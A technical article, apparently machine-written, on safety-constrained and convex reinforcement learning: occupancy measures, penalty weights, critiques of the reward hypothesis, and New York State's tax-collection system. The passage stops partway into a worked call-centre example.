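# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning in driving, cybersecurity and finance: where cumulative reward falls short

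## Rewards, occupancy measures and safety limits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and enters a new situation. Its task is usually to collect as much reward as it can over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do, and papers in that field often justify the limits with examples such as self-driving cars, the defence of computer networks or the management of money. Since about 2020, several papers have also questioned whether the goal should be to maximise reward. If an agent should behave like a particular expert, or divide its time between situations in chosen proportions, its goal need not be a sum of rewards. Whether driving, cybersecurity and finance really contain such goals depends on the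 fields themselves, but the question first needs some definitions.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, and a distribution ρ over starting states. The process is called Markov because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s, so the agent's choices can be random.

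Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. One can read this as impatience, or as a 10% chance at every step that the run ends. The cumulative reward of a policy is the average, over all the runs that the policy might produce, of the discounted total:

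V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

If no single reward exceeds 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The function r is fixed, so a state-action pair earns the same reward on the first visit and on the hundredth. Much of the dispute over cumulative reward depends on this assumption.

### Where a policy spends its time

One policy can produce endlessly many different runs. The occupancy measure condenses them into a single list of numbers, which gives for every state-action pair the discounted share of time that the policy spends there. Ying, Guo and colleagues, in *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2023, write it λ and define it as

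λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = s, aₖ = a), with k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(sₖ = s, aₖ = a) is the probability that at step k the agent is in state s and takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of λ add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe λ as what remains after averaging out time. If a run stops at a random step, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ of stopping at step k, then λ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step.

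Take an agent that starts in state A and at each step moves to state B with probability 0.5. B is absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves it. The chance of still being in A after k steps is 0.5ᵏ, so with γ = 0.9

λ(A) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18,

and B gets the remaining 0.82. Only the discounting gives A any share at all. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, also treat an undiscounted version, the long-run fraction of steps, and on that definition A's share would be zero, because the agent ends up in B for good.

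Now suppose that each step in A earns a reward of 1 and each step in B earns nothing. Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … ≈ 1.82. Dividing λ(A) by 1 − γ gives the same number, and this is no accident of the example. For any policy and any fixed reward,

V(π) = ⟨r, λ⟩ / (1 − γ),

where ⟨r, λ⟩ is the inner product: multiply each pair's reward by its share of time and add up the results. So cumulative reward is linear in λ. An extra minute in A is worth exactly as much to an agent that has spent hours there as to one that has just arrived.

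### Which occupancy measures are possible

Suppose the 0.5 in the example comes from the agent's policy, which chooses between staying in A and leaving with equal probability. If the policy leaves with probability p instead, A's share becomes λ(A) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p). Four choices of p give the following values.

| Chance p of leaving A | λ(A, stay) | λ(A, leave) | λ(B) | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
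| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/9 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Read as points in space, the four triples of λ lie on one straight segment, which runs from the first row to the last. In larger problems the segment becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cut gem, in as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Its sides come from the flow equations, one for each state s, together with the requirement that no share be negative:

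Σₐ λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) λ(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).

The left side is the time the agent spends in s. The right side is the part that comes from runs starting in s, plus the discounted inflow from every state, including s itself. For A under the fair coin, the equation is 0.18 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.18, up to rounding. Every policy's λ satisfies these equations, and every non-negative solution is the λ of some policy.

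Dividing λ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in the state recovers that policy: π(a | s) = λ(s, a) / Σₐ′ λ(s, a′). In the table's second row, 0.056/0.5 gives the leaving probability of 1/9. In a state that the agent never reaches, the formula would divide zero by zero, so Zahavy and colleagues assign all actions equal probability there, which doesn't affect λ.

Averaging two policies is not the same as averaging their λ, though. The policy that tosses a fair coin at every step is halfway between "always stay" and "always leave", but its λ(A) is 0.18, while the midpoint of the λ(A) values for those two policies is 0.55. An agent can reach that midpoint by tossing one coin at the start of the run and following "always stay" or "always leave" from then on. It can also leave A with probability 1/11 at every step, which yields the same λ.

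### Limits on average and limits at every step

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions to the reward. A cost c(s, a) might be 1 whenever the agent enters a dangerous state, and the designer sets a ceiling d on the cumulative cost. Since cumulative cost is linear in λ for the same reason as cumulative reward, the whole problem becomes

maximise ⟨r, λ⟩ / (1 − γ)
subject to ⟨c, λ⟩ / (1 − γ) ≤ d, the flow equations, and λ ≥ 0.

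This is a linear program, and reliable general-purpose solvers for linear programs have existed for decades. Ying and colleagues credit the formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They write the ceiling as 0, because subtracting (1 − γ)d from the cost of every step turns a ceiling of d into an equivalent ceiling of 0.

Suppose each step in A now adds one unit of risk as well as its reward of 1, and the limit d is 5. Staying forever adds up to 10 units of risk, which breaks the limit. Leaving at once adds only 1 but gives up most of the reward. The best policy, in the table's second row, leaves with probability 1/9 at each step, and no policy without randomness does as well. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with the general result that some optimal policy keeps the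 same rule at all times, but that rule may have to be random. They mention the need for randomness in connection with several constraints, but this example shows that one constraint is enough to require it.

The best policy within the safety limit also uses its entire risk allowance whenever every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks that limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a short proof. Suppose an optimal occupancy measure λ left some of the allowance unused. Moving λ slightly along the straight line towards an unconstrained optimum would increase the reward, by linearity, and still respect the limit, so λ could not have been optimal. An engineer who sets the limit d a little too high should therefore expect the agent to use the excess.

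Kushwaha and colleagues define λ with the factor 1 − γ but write cumulative reward and cost as inner products without dividing by it. This omission doesn't change how policies rank by reward, but it makes a given cost limit looser. At γ = 0.9, a ceiling of 5 on the undivided product would permit a true cumulative cost of 50.

The expected-cost limit discussed so far bounds the average cost over many runs, which can hide large differences between individual runs. Under the example's best policy, a run exceeds the ceiling of 5 once the agent has spent seven steps in A, which happens in about 49% of runs. A second agent tosses a single weighted coin at the start. With probability 4/9 it stays in A forever, at a cost of 10, and otherwise it leaves at once, at a cost of 1. Its average cost is 5 and its λ is identical to the first agent's. Any goal or limit written in terms of λ therefore gives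 the same result for both agents, even if their costs vary very differently from run to run.

A hard limit must hold at every step of every run. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples the maximum torque of a robot's motors, since exceeding it even once can damage the machine, and the minimum distance between a car and its surroundings. In a finite model with known forbidden pairs, one can write such a limit in terms of λ by assigning a cost of 1 to each forbidden pair and setting d to 0. A cumulative cost of zero then means that the agent has no chance of ever entering a forbidden pair. But the guarantees that Ying and colleagues prove assume that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, which is impossible here because the cumulative cost cannot fall below zero.

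### From linear to convex

The constrained convex MDP keeps the polytope and relaxes the rest. Ying and colleagues state it as

maximise f(λ) subject to g(λ) ≤ 0,

where λ again satisfies the flow equations, f is concave and g is convex. A concave function looks like a dome. Stretch a string between any two points on its surface and the string runs along the surface or beneath it. A convex function looks like a bowl, and there the string runs along the surface or above it. A tilted plane counts as both, which is why the constrained MDP is a special case. The dome shape matters because a climber who keeps going uphill on it cannot get stuck on a lesser peak, and the bowl shape matters because the points where g is at most zero form a region without dents.

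"Spend half of the time in A" is a goal of this kind if scored as f(λ) = −(λ(A) − 0.5)². More time in A raises the score until the share reaches one half, then lowers it. Apprenticeship learning, in which an agent receives no reward and learns from demonstrations to behave like an expert, is another example when f is minus a distance between the agent's λ and the expert's. State-marginal matching, which aims for a distribution over visited states close to a chosen target, also has a goal of this kind.

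Limits, like goals, can be nonlinear in λ. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an agent that pursues an ordinary reward but must keep its λ near an expert's. The designer may want this because the model of the world is reliable only near familiar behaviour. The paper also gives the examples of a minimum on the entropy of λ, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time, and a limit that must hold for every cost function in some plausible set.

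Cumulative reward is guaranteed to be concave, and the permitted set convex, only when both are expressed in terms of λ. *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) gives an ordinary constrained MDP in which cumulative reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the permitted set is not convex. Solving for λ directly avoids this difficulty but requires one unknown for every state-action pair. That is too many for most realistic problems, and much of the work on algorithms looks for ways around it.

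Maximising a concave function f is the same task as minimising the convex function −f, so the same kind of problem can be called "concave" or "convex". Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex function and call the problem a "convex MDP". Ying and colleagues maximise a concave function but still called their problem a "convex CMDP" in 2023, because optimisation researchers apply "convex" to the whole class of problems. In the extended version, *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2024), Ying, Guo and colleagues flip the sign of the constraint so that g is concave too, and rename the problem a "concave CMDP". Terms still vary. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses both "constrained convex MDPs" and "general-utility" reinforcement learning, while *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning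 with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses "concave utility reinforcement learning".

### The claim about three sectors

Ying and colleagues open their 2023 paper with goals that go beyond cumulative reward, such as apprenticeship learning and state-marginal matching. They then write that the agent also faces safety constraints in "many safety-critical applications of convex MDP problems", and give autonomous driving, cyber-security and financial management as examples. They cite one paper for each: for driving, a 2018 paper by Fisac and colleagues on a safety framework for robots that learn; for cybersecurity, a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues on inferring an opponent's aims; and for finance, a 2010 paper by Abe and colleagues on debt collection.

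In their 2020 NeurIPS paper, Ding and colleagues had already used almost the same sentence, with the same three papers plus a fourth for robotics, to motivate ordinary constrained MDPs, where the goal and limits are both sums. Two of those authors, Kaiqing Zhang and Tamer Başar, had also co-written the cybersecurity paper. Earlier that year, *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used collision avoidance in self-driving cars and legal and business restrictions in financial management to motivate the same ordinary model. The longer version of the NeurIPS paper, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), repeats the four sectors without connecting them to convex goals. Ying and colleagues added the words "of convex MDP problems" but no new evidence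 for the list. Their extended version explicitly refers to applying concave MDP frameworks in these domains.

So the 2023 sentence combines an older claim, that agents in these sectors work under safety limits, with a newer one, that their goals call for a convex MDP. A paper can support the first claim without supporting the second. The cases below cover the three cited papers and others from the same fields. Each case describes whether the goal is something other than a sum of rewards, whether the safety limit applies on average or at every step, and whether the results come from simulation or actual use.

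## What a single fixed reward cannot express

There are two separate arguments that cumulative reward is too narrow. The first concerns safety limits and applies even when the goal is an ordinary sum of rewards. The second is that some goals are not sums, which is a problem even without a safety limit. A problem with a single state is enough to show both.

At every step an agent chooses between going fast, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and going slow, which gives a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. There is only one state, so the occupancy measure λ has two entries, the share p of fast steps and the share 1 − p of slow ones. The average reward and average cost per step are both p.

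### A limit on the average cost

Suppose the average cost may not exceed 0.3. The best policy then uses the whole allowance and goes fast 30% of the time. Now suppose the designer replaces the explicit limit with a fixed penalty weight μ, so that the agent maximises r − μc. A fast step then earns 1 − μ and a slow step earns 0. If μ is below 1, the agent always goes fast, at an average cost of 1. If μ is above 1, it always goes slow and earns nothing. At μ = 1 both actions earn 0, so every value of p is equally good.

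A more carefully designed reward doesn't help, because any fixed reward assigns one number to going fast and one to going slow, and either one number is larger or the two are equal.

The weight μ = 1 is nevertheless right in one sense, because it gives the value of the best permitted policy. Suppose the agent also receives μ for each unit of allowance it leaves unused, so its total is p + μ(0.3 − p). It can then get 1 − 0.7μ by always going fast or 0.3μ by always going slow. The larger of these amounts is lowest at μ = 1, where both equal 0.3, which is what the best permitted policy earns. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem that this lowest maximum equals the best permitted reward in constrained MDPs generally. They add that the best permitted policies always maximise the penalised reward at the right weight.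 Many other policies may maximise it too. In the example, every policy gets 0.3 at μ = 1, so the weight doesn't identify the best permitted one.

Their own example has the same structure. An agent moves between a base and two sites, and must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to base. Choosing by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. A single fixed reward would replace the two requirements with a fixed bonus for each step at a site, while each step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every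 policy is optimal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. A problem with a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes the same action whenever the agent is in the same state, but the optimal policies of a constrained problem are often all random. In those cases, the right penalty weight must produce a tie. A fixed penalty can be enough if the best permitted policy is deterministic. For example, with a ceiling of 0 instead of 0.3, the agent should always go slow, and any μ above 1 achieves that.

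### A goal with its peak in the middle

If there is no limit and the agent should instead go fast exactly half of the time, its score is f(p) = −(p − 0.5)², where p is the fraction of time it goes fast. Under a fixed reward, the agent's average is p r(fast) + (1 − p) r(slow). This is a straight line in p, so it is either flat or highest at one end, and it cannot have its only peak at 0.5.

The same holds in any finite MDP. Since cumulative reward is linear in λ, some corner of the polytope always attains the maximum, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. This also follows without geometry, because under a fixed reward, what the agent can still earn from a state does not depend on how it got there. Some action in that state is therefore at least as good as the others, and the agent can take it every time without losing reward. Zahavy and colleagues use this fact to prove that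 some convex MDPs have no equivalent fixed reward. In their example, an agent should spread its time as evenly as possible, and a deterministic policy may be far from best.

However, the argument covers fewer goals than it may seem to. If f peaks at a corner, a fixed reward can single out the same policy. One example is imitating an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. The goal can be written as minimizing the distance between the agent's λ and the expert's, which is nonlinear, but a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other makes copying the expert the only way to earn the full amount. Someone who writes a goal as a nonlinear function of λ must still show that no fixed reward would lead to the same behaviour.

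### A reward that changes during learning

Zahavy and colleagues accept that a fixed reward can fail and let the reward change. In each round of learning, the agent receives a new reward computed from its behaviour so far. Let λ̄ be the average occupancy measure of its policies up to now, and suppose the next policy, with occupancy measure λ, moves that average a small fraction ε of the way towards λ. Then

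f(λ̄ + ε(λ − λ̄)) ≈ f(λ̄) + ε ⟨∇f(λ̄), λ − λ̄⟩,

where the gradient ∇f(λ̄) lists how quickly f rises as each entry of λ̄ grows. The next policy affects only the term ⟨∇f(λ̄), λ⟩. That term is an ordinary cumulative reward, up to the factor 1 − γ, with r = ∇f(λ̄), so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

In the example, the gradient gives a reward of 1 − 2p̄ for a fast step and 0 for a slow one, where p̄ is the average share of fast steps so far. Suppose the first policy always goes fast, so that p̄ = 1. A fast step now earns −1, so the second policy always goes slow, which brings p̄ to the goal of 0.5. In the third round a fast step earns 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If it picks fast, p̄ rises to 2/3 and a fast step earns −1/3, so the next policy always goes slow and brings p̄ back to 0.5. The swings shrink, with p̄ at 3/5 after the fifth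 round and 4/7 after the seventh.

Yet every policy during training is either always fast or always slow, and both have the lowest possible score, −0.25, so stopping and keeping the latest policy would gain nothing. Only the average converges, and there are two ways to use it. One can draw one of the stored policies at random for each run, or recover a single random policy from the averaged λ, which in this example means flipping a fair coin at each step.

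Zahavy and colleagues derive the method as a game between the agent and a second player who sets the rewards. For every p, −(p − 0.5)² is the minimum of y(p − 0.5) + y²/4 over all numbers y. The second player picks y, the reward for a fast step, to make this sum small, and the agent picks p to make it large. Each player's regret is the shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight. If the average regret of both shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds, the score of the averaged λ approaches the best score at the same rate. The game settles at y = 0, where the agent is indifferent between all policies, as it was at μ = 1, so even the perfect final reward cannot recover the policy.

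Smaller steps avoid the swings in this example. If the current policy goes fast 80% of the time, a fast step has a reward of −0.6, so a small update lowers the share a little. The reward shrinks to zero as the share approaches one half. Milosevic and Scherf argue that actor-critic methods already work this way, because they estimate how much better or worse each action is than the current policy and then change the policy slightly. Such methods should therefore work about as well with a nonlinear f as with a linear one, as long as f has a gradient. Q-learning, another standard family, can't be applied directly because it looks for the optimal policy under the given reward, which is the wrong policy when the goal is nonlinear.

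The same reply can be made for limits, with μ changing during training. The drawback, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, is that the usual methods oscillate around the solution. An agent can therefore break the limit in every second episode and still have a total violation of zero, because its overcautious episodes cancel the others. Their remedy includes a small bonus for entropy, which here means the randomness of the policy's choices. In the fast-or-slow problem, a bonus of τ times the entropy gives each μ exactly one best p, which is 0.3 when μ = 1 + 0.85τ. They prove that with suitable settings the latest policy converges, not only the average. However, the entropy bonus is itself nonlinear in λ, so adding it turns an ordinary constrained MDP into a convex one.

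### Putting the past into the state

An agent that can count does not need to act at random. If its state includes a counter that repeatedly runs from 1 to 10, it can go fast on counts 1 to 3 and slow on the rest, which gives a long-run average cost of 0.3. A fixed reward of +1 for a fast step on counts 1 to 3 and −1 for a fast step on any other count makes this the only optimal policy. But the designer has to know the policy in advance to write such a reward.

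Calvo-Fullana and colleagues automate the idea by making μ part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for each possible μ. After training, μ rises whenever the cost is above the limit and falls whenever it is below. With a step size of 0.1, a fast step raises μ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 and a slow step lowers it by 0.03. The agent goes fast while μ is below 1 and slow while it is above. Since this keeps μ close to 1, the rises and falls must balance in the long run, which requires 30% of the steps to be fast.

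Here μ works as a memory of past violations. The example also shows how weak a limit on long-run average cost can be. Starting from μ = 0, the agent goes fast for 15 steps in a row. It never makes up for the excess of about ten units of cost, which vanishes from the average only because the run continues indefinitely.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages respect the limits with probability one under standard conditions, including that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This guarantee is stronger than an expected-cost limit because it applies to each run separately, but it still allows temporary violations within a run. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a margin that shrinks with the step size. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and it did so in each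 of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee requires μ to keep changing, because if μ were fixed at any value other than 1, the fast-or-slow agent would go back to always choosing fast or always choosing slow.

In a newer version, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*) keep the accumulated violation z in the state and add Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to the agent's usual reward at each step, where z′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero for z ≤ 0, equals mz²/(2W) up to z = W, and then continues as a straight line of slope m. Over a run that starts at z = 0, the intermediate Φ terms cancel, so the total is the ordinary reward minus Φ of the final violation.

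In the fast-or-slow problem, this reward gives a total of N − Φ(N − 0.3T) for N fast steps out of T. If m is above 1, the total is highest where the slope of Φ equals 1, which is at a violation of W/m. The best share of fast steps is therefore 0.3 + W/(mT), up to rounding, and it approaches 30% as the run gets longer. The reward stays fixed during learning, and the designer did not have to work out the policy first.

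Yu and colleagues wanted a fixed reward because a moving penalty weight keeps changing the estimated value of every state, which makes errors harder to control. Their agent learns an unknown environment with finitely many states in one endless run. With earlier computationally efficient algorithms, lost reward and total violation after T steps grew roughly like T^(2/3). Theirs is the first efficient algorithm for which both grow only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, each would be 1,000 after a million steps instead of 10,000. They took the idea of an enlarged state from a 2022 paper by Sootla and colleagues, who set the reward to minus infinity once a run has used up its safety budget, which keeps every run within the budget.

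### The reward hypothesis

A wider dispute underlies these repairs. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent state and action, or on the transition between states. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward can express.

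In one example from Abel and colleagues, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. If the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, its reward is one amount for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. The two acceptable policies together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair includes every choice once. So the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Randomness plays no part in this, since Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies.

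A concave goal partly solves this task. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of picking the first action in the first and second states. The goal −(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² gives both acceptable policies the top score of 0 and both unacceptable ones −1. But an agent that tosses a fair coin in each state also scores 0, even though it picks the same action in both states half the time. Another option is to use several rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

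How common such tasks are depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration some sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set, which is too strong. The fast-or-slow problem is a counterexample because its only deterministic policies are always fast and always slow, and a fixed reward can make either or both optimal.

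*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which preferences a Markov reward can represent if the discount may vary from step to step. It proves that five conditions on preferences between lotteries over possible histories are necessary and sufficient. Any two lotteries must be comparable (completeness), and preferences must not be circular (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them (independence). If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it is (continuity). The fifth condition, which is new, is that adding the same first step to two futures must only scale the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount.

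Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained MDP can violate independence and continuity, and the fast-or-slow problem violates both. Going slow is better than going fast, because going fast breaks the limit. This preference reverses, violating independence, when each option is replaced with a lottery that gives it a 30% chance and otherwise goes slow. The lottery with the fast option has an average cost of 0.3, which is within the limit, and earns 0.3, while the other earns nothing. That lottery, the 30% policy, is the best policy, always slow ranks below it and always fast is worst. Mixing even a tiny share of always fast into the 30% policy breaks the limit, so no mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as always slow, which violates continuity.

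A defender of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences are irrational, and that the designer should decide what a unit of cost is worth. If it is worth less than 1, the agent should always go fast and the ceiling of 0.3 was a mistake. This reply is fair when the designer can trade the cost freely against the reward, but weaker when the ceiling comes from outside, as a legal limit does, because the designer then has no value to assign to a unit of cost. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the related difficulty that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that are always comparable and measurable on a single scale.

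In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when an agent has several rewards and a rule for trading them off, one Markov reward can replace them only if the rule is a fixed weighted sum. A single Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. They also prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion.

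Much depends, however, on Skalse and Abate's standard of success, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones. If the reward only needs to make the desired policy optimal, they note, it can do so for any deterministic policy that follows the same rule at all times. In the fast-or-slow problem with a ceiling of 0, for example, a penalty weight of 2 leads the agent to the right policy, always slow, but it also ranks every other policy by its cost alone. That ranking happens to be correct here, but it would be wrong if a third action were safe but useless and a fourth were dangerous but high-reward.

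Adding memory to the state resolves several of the counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues say the task of choosing different actions violates their fifth condition, and they cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the problem by constructing new states. If the state includes the previous action, a fixed reward can favor choosing the other one. Bowling and colleagues point to the same remedy for an agent that seeks steady returns and must know what it has already earned. Abel and Ho mention a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents whose state includes a "stock", a running record of past rewards, so they can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

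The limitation therefore applies to a reward that stays fixed and depends only on the original states and actions, not to reward-based learning in general. Zahavy and colleagues use an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm inside their method and change the reward between rounds, while Yu and colleagues keep the reward fixed and enlarge the state.

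## Tax collection in New York: a deployed system with cumulative reward and linear limits

For financial management, Ying and colleagues cite *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010), which describes a system that IBM and the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance built to decide which tax debtors to approach, when and how. The department began using it in December 2009. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), some of them department officials, report on the system's first full year in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*.

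The department collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes and has more than a million debtors. Before the new system, it relied on simple rules. For example, business debts above a certain amount went to field agents, and every case in the call centre followed the same path, from a phone call to seizing money from a bank account or wages.

### From tax debts to a decision problem

A state describes one taxpayer's case at one moment, using about 200 features, including the total debt, the tax paid last year, the number of bankruptcies and the days since the last warrant. Abe and colleagues had profiles of over 2 million taxpayers and typically trained on about a million records from a couple of hundred thousand of them.

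The reward is the money collected, and the goal is to maximize its expected discounted sum. Miller and colleagues write that the reward can "optionally" reflect other measures of compliance, but neither paper describes such a measure in use.

New York must file a tax warrant, which is a legal claim on a debtor's assets, before it can issue a levy, which orders a bank or another third party to hand over the debtor's money. The warrant itself seizes nothing, so a system that counted only the next payment, and not later ones, would undervalue it. Much of the warrant's value lies in the levy it later permits, but probably not all. Some debtors presumably pay once the state has a claim on their property, since Miller and colleagues attribute over $250 million a year to warrants and over $150 million to levies.

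The MDP treats cases with and without a warrant as different states. The value of issuing a warrant therefore includes what the department can expect to collect once the case has one.

### Limits on hours, numbers and individual actions

Abe and colleagues list the average staff time for each action and a daily cap on its use:

| Action | Staff hours | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
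| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Income execution (taking part of a debtor's wages) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Transfer to a district office | 0 | 5,910 |

Each office also has its own supply of hours. The call centre has 225 a day, the team for high-value cases has 97.5, and the four district offices in the published example have between 30 and 172.5. Transferring a case takes no time but creates work for the office that receives it.

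About 300 legal and business rules restrict what the department may do in each case. Staff may not levy a taxpayer who has no completed warrant, send a letter to an invalid address, or write to someone with an active promise to pay. A rules engine checks every case and lists the permitted actions. The system can choose only from that list, so it enforces these hard limits without having to learn under a cost ceiling of zero.

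The limits on staff time required a change to the standard constrained MDP. In Altman's version, the discounted cost over a whole run must stay below a ceiling B. Abe and colleagues instead require

E[ C(s, a) ] ≤ B′,

where C is the cost of an action in hours, the average runs over the current population of taxpayers and the actions that the policy assigns to them, and B′ is the new ceiling. The limit applies every time the system allocates actions.

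If the mix of taxpayers never changes, the two versions are equivalent with B′ = (1 − γ)B, because every day then uses the same number of hours. Otherwise, the cumulative version can allow impossible plans. With γ = 0.9 per day, 225 hours a day add up to 2,250 discounted hours. Using 450 hours today and 200 on every later day gives the same total, but the call centre doesn't have 450 hours today.

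The new limit is still an average, but over many taxpayers on one day rather than many possible runs, so it controls the planned workload directly. Actual hours can differ from the plan because some calls take longer than 0.14 hours.

Abe and colleagues assume that the department's actions barely alter the overall mix of taxpayers, so they can estimate this mix from past records. This makes each allocation problem much simpler than the general linear program for a constrained MDP, because it needs no flow equations. Instead, the estimated value of each action includes its effect on later cases.

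### Constrained advantage updating

To estimate these values, Abe and colleagues adapt a method called advantage updating, which Leemon Baird published in 1994. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted money from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = ( Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′) ) / Δt,

where the maximum covers all actions a′ and Δt is the time until the next recorded state. The best action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative ones. Dividing by Δt makes cases comparable when the department looks at some after a week and at others after several months.

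The method begins by fitting a regression that predicts the reward per unit of time from the state and action. With these first estimates, it finds the best allocation that the limits permit for the whole population. Then, for each record in the data, it computes a new target,

A* + ( r + γ^Δt V(s′) − V(s) ) / Δt,

where A* is the advantage of the action in the current allocation, r is the payment received, and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the present and next states. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, fits the regression again and computes a new allocation. Finally, it updates V and shifts the advantages so that the chosen action's advantage moves towards zero. Each further round carries information about later payments back to earlier actions.

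Ordinary advantage updating would choose the best action for each taxpayer separately, but the constrained version has to choose for all taxpayers together because two of them may need the same hour of staff time. A warrant therefore gains no value from a levy that the office has no time to carry out.

The regression divides taxpayers into segments in which actions have similar effects. If R(x, a) is the estimated benefit of action a in segment x, M(x, a) is the number of taxpayers there who get it, and n(x) is the size of the segment, the allocation is a linear program:

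maximise Σ R(x, a) M(x, a)
subject to Σ C(x, a) M(x, a) ≤ B′ and, for every segment, Σₐ M(x, a) = n(x).

"No action" counts as an action, so the last condition can always be met. The printed formula for the hours limit sums over individual records instead of segments, which is probably a mistake because it would count the same hours many times. In the deployed version, Abe and colleagues split the segments further by office and by the list of permitted actions, so that all taxpayers in a segment face the same rules. The share M(x, a)/n(x) is the probability that the policy assigns action a to a taxpayer in segment x.

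### One day in the call centre

Suppose the call centre has 1,500 debtors with a warrant and 3,000 without one. The hours below are published, but the dollar values are invented. A levy requires a warrant and brings in $900 on average, while a phone call brings in $500 from any debtor.

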